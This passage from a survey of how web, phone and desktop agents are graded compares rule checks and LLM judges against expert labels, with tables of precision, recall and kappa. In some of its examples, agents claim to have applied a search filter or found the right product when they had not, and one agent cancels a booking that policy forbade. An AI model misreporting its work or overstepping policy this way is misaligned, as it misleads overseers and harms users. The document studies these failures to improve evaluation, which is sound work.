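Nine of the twelve judges share a simple design by Lù and colleagues. A single prompt contains the goal, every action with the agent's reasoning for it, and the final page. The page is either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a structured text outline of the page's elements. Two more judges are versions of Pan and colleagues' judge, rebuilt with GPT-4o. The last judge, NNetNav, uses a model to summarise how the page changed at each step and then rate the run from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or more is a pass.

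### Equally many errors, in opposite directions

The table compares each grader's verdicts on success with the experts' labels. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

| Grader | Final page shown as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The benchmarks' rules** | – | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9 |
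| Qwen2.5-VL | text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | text | 68.8% | 81.6% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | text | 67.7% | 79.0% | 72.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | text | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8 |
| Pan and colleagues' judge | description | 67.7% | 71.9% | 69.7 |
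| Pan and colleagues' judge | screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 69.5 |
| NNetNav | summary of changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1 |

Lù and colleagues write that no judge exceeds 70% precision, and that 30% of runs are therefore wrongly marked as successful. The second part is a slip: the 30% is a share of the judge's passes, not of all runs. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind them:

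| 1,106 test runs | Rules | GPT-4o judge (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes it passed | 165 | 245 |
| False passes | 32 | 106 |
| False fails | 130 | 50 |
| Failures it failed | 779 | 705 |
| Raw agreement with experts | 85% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The judge's 106 false passes make up 30% of its 351 passes, 13% of the failed runs and about 10% of all runs.

The rules were wrong on 162 runs and the judge on 156, but four fifths of the rules' errors were false fails, while two thirds of the judge's were false passes. The experts found that 26.7% of the runs succeeded. The judge would have put the success rate at 31.7% and the rules at 17.8%, so the rules were further from the experts' figure despite their much better precision.

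Lù and colleagues treat precision as the main measure because developers may train an agent on the runs that a judge passed, and the agent would learn to repeat any failures among them. But when Pan and colleagues used judges to decide whether an agent should retry a task, false fails seemed to do more harm than false passes, because an agent told to redo a finished task nearly always spoiled it.

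Averages over the five benchmarks also hide large differences. On WorkArena, the rules passed 34 of the 37 successful runs and no failed ones. On AssistantBench, they passed only one of the eight successful runs, along with three failed ones. The GPT-4o judge's precision ranged from 63% on VisualWebArena and WorkArena++ to 95% on WorkArena, and no model was the best judge on every benchmark.

### Three different scores for the same agent

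On WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 55.1% of its tasks according to the experts, 64.1% according to the GPT-4o judge and 30.8% according to the rules.

| Agent on WebArena | Experts | GPT-4o judge (text) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rules scored Claude 24 points lower than the experts did but Qwen2.5-VL only four points lower, so Claude's lead over Qwen shrank from 22 points to about one. The judge scored Qwen 19 points higher than the experts did, and the others five to nine points higher. As a result, both the rules and the judge ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts scored it nine points below GPT-4o.

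The reversal rests on only 78 runs per agent. Qwen led by two runs according to the judge and by three according to the rules, while GPT-4o led by seven according to the experts. Gaps this small could easily be chance. VisualWebArena gives firmer evidence that the rules can hide a difference. The experts passed 33 of GPT-4o's 92 runs there and 20 of Qwen's, but the rules passed 16 for each agent.

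The judge used the same model as one of the agents but did not favour that agent. Over all five benchmarks, it raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points, Claude's by 5 and Qwen's by 9, and left Llama's almost unchanged.

Because these errors are uneven, the correction formula from the first section also gives wrong results if it uses the same error rates for every agent. Over the four agents on WebArena, the judge's recall was 89.1% and its false-pass rate was 23.6%. With those rates, the formula gives corrected pass rates of 44% for Qwen and 40% for GPT-4o, which is still the wrong order. It gives 6% for Llama, although the experts passed 22% of Llama's runs. The paper does not provide the judge's error rates for each agent. Its appendix has a separate table for each agent, but all four repeat the pooled figures. Llama's table includes results on VisualWebArena, which Llama never attempted.

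### Why the rules reject good runs

In one WebArena task, the agent has to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. One agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule marked the run as failed because it accepts only the exact reply "Acadia National Park".

Under a rule like this, an agent that tends to answer in full sentences will lose more points than one that replies with only a name. This may be why the rules lower some agents' scores so much more than others', but Lù and colleagues did not test this explanation.

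The audit by Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, found the opposite fault in WebArena, where phrase searches and an overly lenient model judge accepted bad answers. In the AgentRewardBench sample, however, false fails outnumber false passes by 55 to 17, so the checks understate the agents' success overall. These figures are for the original WebArena, not the corrected edition, WebArena Verified.

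### Why the judges accept bad runs

Lù and colleagues read through the mistakes of a GPT-4o judge and describe four kinds, without counting how common each one is.

In the first example, a user wanted the page for the product in the second row and second column. The Qwen agent opened the second product in the first row, then wrote that, based on the layout, it had the right one. The judge repeated this claim and passed the run. The judge had no screenshot, so it could not easily have checked the position.

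The agent's account also misled the judge on a WorkArena++ task that required a search filter for a particular ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, though it had applied no filter. The judge wrote that the agent had applied the filter.

Model judges made other errors even though the prompt contained all the information they needed to avoid them. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, stopped there and reported that it had found it. The judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal, although the agent's message mentioned only finding it.

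In the last example, the task was to find the shortest driving time between an animal shelter in Pittsburgh and a park. The Qwen agent got the answer on screen, but its final action was to report the task as impossible, so the user received no answer. The judge passed the run, correctly noting that the travel time was visible.

A person who looked at the cart or read the last command would catch the last two errors in seconds. Better screenshots would not necessarily help a model judge catch them, but a prompt that made it list each requirement and find the action that met it might help more.

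The judges did worst on the question about side effects. The experts found unnecessary and potentially harmful actions in 72 of the 1,106 runs. The GPT-4o judge flagged 66 of those, but it flagged about 860 runs in total, so its precision was 7.7%. It was better at detecting agents that repeated actions without making progress, with 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but recognising a side effect requires knowing which actions the task required.

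### More input did not help

Lù and colleagues varied what information about the final page they gave their GPT-4o mini judge. They always gave it the goal, the actions and the agent's reasoning.

| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7 |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8 |
| Text | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6 |

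Adding the second format brought no benefit. The researchers conclude that more information distracts the judge, but the differences in F1 between the last three rows of the table are about a point or less, too small to show that the second format did harm.

In the first row, the judge did not see the final page, yet it scored only four or five points lower on F1. It must therefore have based most of its verdicts on the agent's steps and stated reasons, the kind of dependence that the first section warned about. However, the judge was GPT-4o mini, a weak model even in 2025, and the researchers did not repeat this test with stronger ones.

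*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later provided better evidence that extra screenshots distract judges. In its experiments, a judge always received the screenshot that decided the case, along with other images. Adding more screenshots from the same run lowered the judge's F1, but adding meaningless images of the same size did not. The drop therefore came from similar-looking pages distracting the judge, not from the length of the prompt.

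A judge trained to read long runs may assess them better. *SEAgent* (2025) notes that the original judges were given only the final state and the list of actions. It describes a small open model trained to read the screenshots from the whole run. This model's precision on AgentRewardBench was 71.6%, slightly above that of the best original judge.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The agents and judges date from early 2025. A judge's precision also depends on the agents it grades, as the first section showed, so these figures may not hold for stronger agents.

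The samples are small once the results are split by benchmark and agent. On WebArena, one run changes an agent's score by 1.3 points, and the 95% interval around Claude's 55.1% extends about 11 points either way. On WorkArena, each agent had 16 test runs, so one run changes its score by six points. On AssistantBench, the four agents had only eight successes in total.

The experts settled their disagreements by discussion, which probably improved the labels for ambiguous runs. But a group can agree on a wrong answer, and nobody outside this one regraded the results. The 89.3% agreement rate also covers only one agent on one benchmark. If the two experts were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each was wrong on about 6% of those runs. The rules and the best judge each disagreed with the labels on about 14% of runs, so label errors could account for an appreciable part of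 their measured error.

### Later judges on the same runs

Because the runs and labels are public, other researchers have used them to test new judges.

| Judge | Published | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | April 2025 | 73.7% | 71.2% | 72.4 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | April 2025 | 82.0% | 47.8% | 60.4 |
| OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | June 2026 | 72.8% | 72.5% | 72.7 |
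| SeekJudge-9B | July 2026 | 74.2% | 79.2% | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning* | November 2026 | 81.1% | 65.2% | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning* | November 2026 | 89.3% | 54.3% | 67.6 |

*On 292 of the runs, so not directly comparable with the other rows.

WebJudge, from *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), selects the screenshots relevant to the task's key requirements and judges the run from those and the list of actions. It used the same version of GPT-4o as the best original judge, so the comparison isolates the effect of the method. WebJudge's precision was four points higher than that judge's, and its recall was twelve points lower. Its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 5.9 points per agent and benchmark, compared with 8.1 for the original judge and 9.8 for the rules. On WebArena, it also ranked all four agents in the same order as the experts.

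With the reasoning model o4-mini, WebJudge nearly matched the precision of the rules but missed more than half of the successful runs. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on WebArena at 33.3%, slightly above the rules' figure but far below the experts' 55.1%. On average, its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points, more than the rules' did. *An Illusion of Progress?* describes this version of WebJudge as overly conservative. High precision alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a judge for a leaderboard.

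Two later papers describe small judges meant for training agents. *OpenWebRL* (2026) claims the best F1 and recall for its larger judge, but in its own table the 2025 GPT-4o judge with screenshots scores higher on both, at 73.7% and 80.3%. The paper reasonably argues that the test understates its judge's performance. The judge normally also receives feedback from the browser after each step, and these older runs include only fragments of that feedback.

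SeekJudge-9B has the highest F1 of any judge on the full data. It turns the run into a text timeline, then inspects one screenshot at a time to answer a specific question. Wan and colleagues stress that it beats the rules by 9.5 points of F1, but their comparison omits the best judge from April 2025, which it beats by only 0.7 points. SeekJudge is, however, far smaller than GPT-4o and more precise.

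The newest results are from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which compares judges that reason in text with cheaper models built only to output a decision. Experts judged 92 of its 292 runs successful, a rate of 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 made six false passes and 42 false fails, which would put the success rate at 19%. GPT-5.6 was less strict, with 14 false passes and 32 false fails. Both judges understated the agents' success rate, as the rules did, whereas the judges tested in 2025 overstated it.

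This strictness comes partly from the paper's cut-off, which counts a judge's success score of 0.5 or more as a pass. Opus 5.5 was the best of the 18 judges at ranking runs, and gave a randomly chosen successful run a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one 93% of the time. A lower cut-off would therefore recover many of the missed successes but add some false passes, and choosing it would require labelled runs. The experts may also have been too generous in some of the 42 false fails, which only a blind regrading could establish.

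F1 is misleading here. Kev-4B, a small open model, has the highest F1 of the 18 judges, at 75.0. Its precision of 65.3% and recall of 88.0% are similar to those of the judges of early 2025. It was clearly worse than Opus 5.5 at telling successes from failures, but the cut-off of 0.5 happened to favor its F1.

Side effects remain difficult for model judges to detect. The best F1 was 35 in November 2026, compared with 21 among the original judges, and Opus 5.5 reached 30. Benchmark designers who want to penalise agents for unnecessary and harmful actions still cannot leave the detection to a model judge.

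## Live websites, phones and desktops: judging from screenshots

Most of the benchmarks described so far run in environments their builders control, so the builders can reset the database before each run and inspect it afterwards. They can't do either on live sites such as Amazon or Google Flights. Tasks on live sites also often lack a fixed correct answer. For *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote reference answers for 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, but considered only 22.3% of the answers stable, even in the short term. The other tasks had many acceptable answers, required something open-ended such as a summary, or depended on information that changes, such as ticket prices.

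Checking the agent's route against a reference route is unreliable, because a task usually has several good routes and the sites keep changing. *An Illusion of Progress?* revisited 650 tasks from the older benchmark Mind2Web and found that 47% had become impossible or had an outdated reference route.

The remaining evidence is the screenshots saved during the run. A grader has to find the few that matter, such as one showing a date filter or the contents of a shopping cart. Some changes never appear on screen.

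### How WebVoyager validated its judge

He et al. used GPT-4V as the judge. It received the task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots, but not the list of actions. To test the judge, three people judged the same 300 runs from all the screenshots and actions, then agreed on a label for each.

| Screenshots given to GPT-4V | Raw agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
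| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The three people also had a kappa of 0.70 among themselves before they discussed their verdicts, though this was calculated with a version of the measure for several graders. By this test, GPT-4V was about as reliable as a person.

The test covered a single agent whose runs lasted at most 15 steps. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) describes the resulting standard protocol, in which the judge sees the final answer and the last 15 screenshots. Fifteen screenshots covered a whole run in 2024, but a run by OpenAI's Operator, released a year later, often produces more than 100.

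WebVoyager also provides early evidence that a judge may favor an agent built on its own model. The paper tested agents built on GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and had each model judge all three. Each judge gave its own agent the highest score. For the two OpenAI models the lead was under two points, which could be noise, but Claude put its own agent 6.5 points ahead, while both other judges ranked that agent last.

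### Online-Mind2Web: people grade 1,800 runs

By early 2025, the makers of the agents Operator and Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. *An Illusion of Progress?* questioned whether web agents were that good and introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The paper grades difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, with 83 easy tasks (up to five steps), 143 medium and 74 hard (eleven or more).

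Six agents attempted every task. At least two people labelled each run from the task, the actions and the screenshots, and a third settled any disagreement. Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, about 30 percentage points below its published WebVoyager result, and Browser Use succeeded on 30.0%, about 60 points below its own. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, scored 30.7%, slightly higher than three of the five newer agents.

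People can't grade 1,800 runs every time someone releases an agent, so the researchers designed WebJudge, the model judge whose AgentRewardBench results appeared in the previous section. WebJudge first lists the task's key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those at or above a threshold.

The table compares WebJudge with the people's labels, and with WebVoyager's judge on the same runs. Both judges use o4-mini.

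| Agent | Success rate: people | Success rate: WebJudge | WebJudge agrees with people | WebVoyager's judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% | – |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% | 80.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 74.3% |
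| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 78.3% |

WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time on average, clearly better than the older judge's 78.7%. But for the four weaker agents, a judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with people about 70% of the time. WebJudge also understated the scores of the top two agents, Claude 3.7 by nine points and Operator by three, which more than doubled Operator's lead.

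Whether WebJudge scores agents too high or too low depends on the model it uses. With GPT-4o instead of o4-mini, it scored all six agents 3 to 11 points too high.

WebJudge is designed to ignore the agent's final answer. Some agents don't give one, and the researchers found that final answers often contained false claims, which led WebVoyager's judge to pass failed runs. But without the answer, WebJudge can't reliably check whether an agent that found the requested information also gave it to the user.

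### Easy tasks and lenient grading

Easy tasks and lenient grading could both explain the high WebVoyager scores. To test whether the tasks were easy, the researchers wrote a crude agent that sends one query to Google and looks for the answer in a page it finds. It solved 51% of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. People graded both sets of runs, so lenient model judges cannot explain the gap. Under human grading, Claude 3.7 also scored 90.4% on the easy tasks in Online-Mind2Web, so simple enough tasks can produce scores near 90% without a lenient model judge.

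The evidence that lenient grading raised scores is less complete. Agreement rates don't show how many points a judge adds, and it's unclear who graded Browser Use's published result. *An Illusion of Progress?* says WebVoyager's judge did, while *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* says people did. The agents also worked under different rules on Online-Mind2Web, where each started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google.

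Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give figures that separate the two effects in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They used their own, stricter model judge, the Universal Verifier, to regrade existing runs by Fara-7B (a small Microsoft model) and an agent built on GPT-5.

| Tasks | Grader | Fara-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | WebVoyager's judge | 74.6% | 90.6% |
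| WebVoyager | Universal Verifier | 37.9% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Universal Verifier | 15.8% | 48.6% |

The first two rows differ only in the grader, and the weaker agent's score drops by 37 points while GPT-5's drops by 20. The lenient judge therefore raised the weaker agent's score more, which cut GPT-5's lead from 33 points to 16. Both scores drop by another 22 points in the last row, where only the tasks change.

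The drop attributed to the grader is probably overstated, because the Universal Verifier is too strict. On labelled runs by Fara-7B, it marked nearly a third of the successes as failures. If its error rates were the same on WebVoyager, the correction formula from the first section puts Fara-7B's true success rate there at roughly 49% to 55%, and lenient grading added 20 to 26 points instead of 37. For GPT-5, the same error rates give an impossible true rate of more than 100%, so the verifier must miss a smaller share of GPT-5's successes. This is another case where a judge's error rates for one agent do not apply to another.

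### A verifier with few false passes

The Universal Verifier writes its rubric from the task alone, before it receives the run. In early versions, one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose requirements that the agent had already met. The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each requirement and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and again with the screenshots, because a mismatch may reveal a false claim. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%.

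A separate pass checks for side effects, such as an item in the cart when the user asked only for a comparison of shipping costs. Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls in total.

Rosset and colleagues tested five judges on two sets of Fara-7B runs with human labels. Their own staff labelled the first set, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the second. These are the outcome verdicts:

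| Judge | Model | False-pass rate, 140 runs | False-fail rate, 140 runs | False-pass rate, 106 runs | False-fail rate, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

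WebJudge with o4-mini was the state of the art in April 2025. On the same runs, the 2026 verifier makes far fewer false passes than WebJudge, but its false-fail rate is about the same on the first set and more than twice as high on the second.

A newer model alone helped less. When Rosset and colleagues ran the older judges with GPT-5.2, false passes fell but false fails rose. On the first set of runs, WebJudge's kappa dropped from 0.44 to 0.33, while the Universal Verifier reached 0.64 with the same model. The judge's design therefore seems to matter, as they argue, but both sets of runs have a weakness that favours their verifier.

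The first author developed the verifier on the 140 runs, in 32 experiments aimed at matching the labels on those runs. Its 1% false-pass rate on the same runs therefore doesn't show how often it would wrongly pass new ones.

The comparison on the 106 runs appears to rest on labels that the verifier had influenced. The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice, first without the verifier's verdict and then after reading its verdict and reasoning. They changed 34 of their verdicts on success, 33 of them to agree with the verifier. By a rough calculation from the other published figures, they passed about 31% of runs at first and 17% after seeing the verifier's output. The error rates in the table imply that about 17 of the 106 runs, or 16%, count as successes, so the table appears to use the second set of verdicts.

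Compared with the blind verdicts, the verifier missed 62% of the successes, and its agreement with them had a kappa of 0.39. Two annotators working blind agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.57. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore depends on the later labels.

The annotators may still have been right to change their minds. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. An annotator passed the run, then changed the verdict after the verifier found a cheaper car in the same search results. To settle whether such changes were right, someone who doesn't know which side gave which verdict would have to regrade the disputed runs. WebVoyager's original judge was clearly lenient by either set of labels, since it passed about 64% of these runs.

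Strict definitions also change what counts as an error. An expert on the team reread 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and rejected eight.

### Phones: elaborate judges and a simple one

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on 931 runs by four agents on Android phones. The tasks came from six benchmarks and involved 59 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion. The students judged 52.8% of the runs successful, so a judge can't do well by failing nearly every run.

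The team adapted five judging methods from earlier benchmarks. One breaks the task into essential steps and looks for each in the screenshots. Another, from SPA-Bench, marks every tap and scroll on the screenshots. The team also added a simple baseline, in which a model receives the task, the actions in order and up to 48 screenshots spaced evenly through the run, then judges whether the agent succeeded.

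Six methods combined with five models gave 30 judges, whose accuracies ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The table shows some of these judges, with false-pass rates calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Method | Model | Accuracy | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 15% | 4% |
| Simple baseline | GPT-5-mini | 90.8% | 14% | 5% |
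| SPA-Bench | GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 15% | 5% |
| AgentRewardBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2% | 13% | 13% |
| SPA-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL | 80.1% | 40% | 2% |
| A3, essential steps | GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 6% | 36% |

The simple baseline matched the best elaborate methods in accuracy. In 25 comparisons where both methods used the same model, it was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none, but the top two methods were statistically tied on every model. With GPT-5-mini, the baseline also used about a sixth of the tokens that SPA-Bench's judge needed.

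Wang, Gu and colleagues adapted WebJudge to phones as well. With GPT-5-mini, it reached 87.6%, three points below the baseline, and used 20 times as many tokens.

This seems to contradict the results on the web, where careful selection of screenshots helped. One likely reason is that phone runs are short. Only 12 of the 931 had more than 48 screenshots, so the baseline nearly always received the whole run and there was little to select. Its accuracy was still 89.6% when the researchers cut the limit to eight screenshots, but fell to 83.8% with only the last one. These results don't show how well the baseline would judge a run of several hundred steps.

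The choice of model affects both how many errors the judges make and whether those errors are mostly false fails or false passes. The researchers looked at runs that at least four of the five adapted methods judged wrongly. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, mostly false fails. In one, the agent created a folder as asked and then moved to another screen, but the judges relied on the last screenshot, which didn't show the folder. With Qwen there were 78, and 71 of them were false passes. In one of these, the agent opened an arbitrary parking lot when the user wanted the nearest one.

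One of the six benchmarks, AndroidWorld, has code that inspects the phone's state, so code, model and human judgments can be compared on the same 205 runs. The published percentages work out to one false pass and ten false fails for the code, and eleven false passes and five false fails for the simple baseline with GPT-5-mini. The code made fewer errors overall. Its errors were mostly false fails, while the baseline's were mostly false passes. The rules and the judges of early 2025 showed the same pattern on AgentRewardBench.

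The study also tested which measures of a judge predict how well it ranks agents. Across the 30 judges, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with F1 and 0.00 with precision.

### Desktops: checks of the final state

On a desktop, the benchmark's builders do control the machine. OSWorld runs each task in a virtual computer, and code checks the files and settings afterwards. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that this code has a low false-pass rate. Its researchers reviewed every run the code had passed in their experiment and found no mistakes. Among the runs the code had failed, two people identified 37 and 35 real successes, with 34 in common. In most of these, the agent had taken a different valid route or the task was ambiguous. The researchers had a stake in finding wrongly failed runs, since their own verifier looked imprecise when they scored it against the code's results.

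Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found the same kind of error with less at stake. They reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and concluded that 16 had succeeded, including eight of the 57 from OSWorld. Another seven had failed because the task was broken, often by a search engine that no longer worked or a CAPTCHA on a live website. Together, these 23 wrong verdicts made up 15.3% of the runs reviewed, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22%.

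Those numbers depend on who reviews the runs. Two models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, Claude Sonnet marked the lowest share of verdicts as wrong, at 7.7%, and one of the human groups marked the highest, at 20.2%.

The models also relied on the screenshots. Without them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and detected 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14. Claude changed 13 verdicts and detected 6 such runs instead of 10.

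There is less evidence on model judges for desktop runs. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses one to filter practice runs for training, and people who had not seen its verdicts agreed with it on 87 of 100 runs it had accepted. This figure is the judge's precision, though the paper calls it accuracy, and it does not measure how many good runs the judge rejected.

### OSWorld-Pro: a verdict on every step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. For each step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours of work.

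The study scores judges by macro-F1. For a yes-or-no label, this is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. People marked about 15% of the feasibility labels "no". A judge that always answered "yes" would agree with them about 85% of the time, but its F1 would be 92 for "yes" and 0 for "no", giving a macro-F1 of 46.

The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning. The middle column shows how well a second person, working independently, matched the labels.

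| | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted (macro-F1) | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible (macro-F1) | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Made progress (macro-F1) | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed (macro-F1) | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Average over the four step labels | 95.4 | 82.0 |
| Subgoals with the correct final status | 95.6% | 94.1% |
| Task score (100 minus the average error) | 96.0 | 93.0 |

The judge is 13 points behind a person on individual steps, but only three points behind on the overall task score, the share of subgoals completed. Most of its mistakes concern feasibility and progress, which don't count toward that score. Marking a subgoal complete at the wrong step doesn't change the score either, because a mark at any step counts. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a judge assessed the individual steps correctly.

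The 93.0 does not apply to the leaderboard's stricter measure, which is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal. If the judge's errors on subgoals were independent, it would judge all nine or so subgoals in a task correctly only 57% of the time. Errors surely cluster in difficult runs, so the real figure should be higher, but the stricter measure needs its own comparison with human judgments.

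GPT-5.6 Sol also judged its own runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues find it reassuring that the model ranked four Claude models above itself on completed tasks. However, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places on the share of feasible subgoals completed. Checking whether the judge favours its own family would require human labels on runs from both companies' models.

Step-level grading shows how a run failed, or how badly a successful one went. A check of the final state gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth. It would also give full marks to a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed everything but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Agents also differ in how soon they abandon an impossible subgoal. Opus 5 stopped after an average of 9.5 steps and Claude Sonnet 5 after 39.8.

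The study also breaks progress down by type of action. Clicks by the open model MiniMax M3 made progress 39% of the time, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. When MiniMax M3's clicks failed, it was often because they missed the button. Developers can learn more about what to fix from this breakdown than from knowing that a task failed. However, the figures rely on the judge's progress labels, which are among its least reliable. A gap of 50 points is still believable, but the 4.5-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 may come from the judge's errors.

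## Customer service and tool calls: a state check, a model judge and people on the same runs

A judge of desktop or web runs must infer from screenshots what the agent changed. In a customer service benchmark such as τ²-bench, code can read the change from the database, so researchers can compare a model judge with a direct check of the outcome. The first section's example of a judge passing a forbidden cancellation came from a study by Im, who applied four automatic graders to the same 2,160 runs and had people label 120 of them.

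The runs cover 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, with 24 runs of each task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025, each made half of the runs. The four graders see different things:

| Grader | What it receives | When it passes a run |
|---|---|---|
| State check | The final database, the reference end state and any required actions | The run matches the reference |
| Judge | The conversation, the tool calls and the customer's instructions | GPT-4.1 mini thinks the run succeeded |
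| Judge with policy | The same, plus the policy document | GPT-4.1 mini thinks the run succeeded |
| Change check | Whether the task called for a database change, and whether one occurred | The two match |

The state check is τ²-bench's own grader. The change check is deliberately crude. It passes an agent that changes the wrong booking, as long as the task required some change. Like the state check, it also passes an agent that does nothing whenever the right course is to refuse. It makes no model calls, but someone has to record in advance whether each task requires a change.

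### One polite cancellation

GPT-4.1 mini was the agent in the forbidden cancellation from the first section. Nothing in the conversation established any of the policy's conditions for a cancellation. The state check failed the run, but the judge passed it. The change check also failed it, because the task called for no change and the agent made one. The judge's prompt does not contain the airline's rules, so Im included the version with the policy.

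### The same wrong verdict twice

Im had the judge grade every run twice, and it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. It matched the state check on only 56.2% of runs:

| | State check: pass | State check: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 1,136 | 929 | 2,065 |
| **Judge: fail** | 17 | 78 | 95 |
| **Total** | 1,153 | 1,007 | 2,160 |

The judge passed 96% of the agents' runs, while the state check passed 53%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed, and Cohen's kappa between the two graders is only about 0.07.

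A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same run again, and valid if the verdict is right. A judge that passed every run would be perfectly reliable but useless. Im's judge is slightly better, because it tends to fail the same few runs each time (kappa between its two verdicts is roughly 0.8). But it also repeats its errors, so a majority vote over more calls to the same judge would hardly help.

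### What people thought of the same runs

The state check can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict, the reference answer or the name of the agent's model. For each run, they judged whether the agent correctly handled a legitimate request or properly refused an illegitimate one, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im drew more runs from some groups than others, then weighted the results to estimate figures for all 2,160 runs.

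These are the results for the first question, task correctness:

| Grader | Agreement with people | False passes, share of all runs | False fails, share of all runs | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 16% | 20% |
| Change check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 50% | 3% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 88% | 0% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 92% | 3% |

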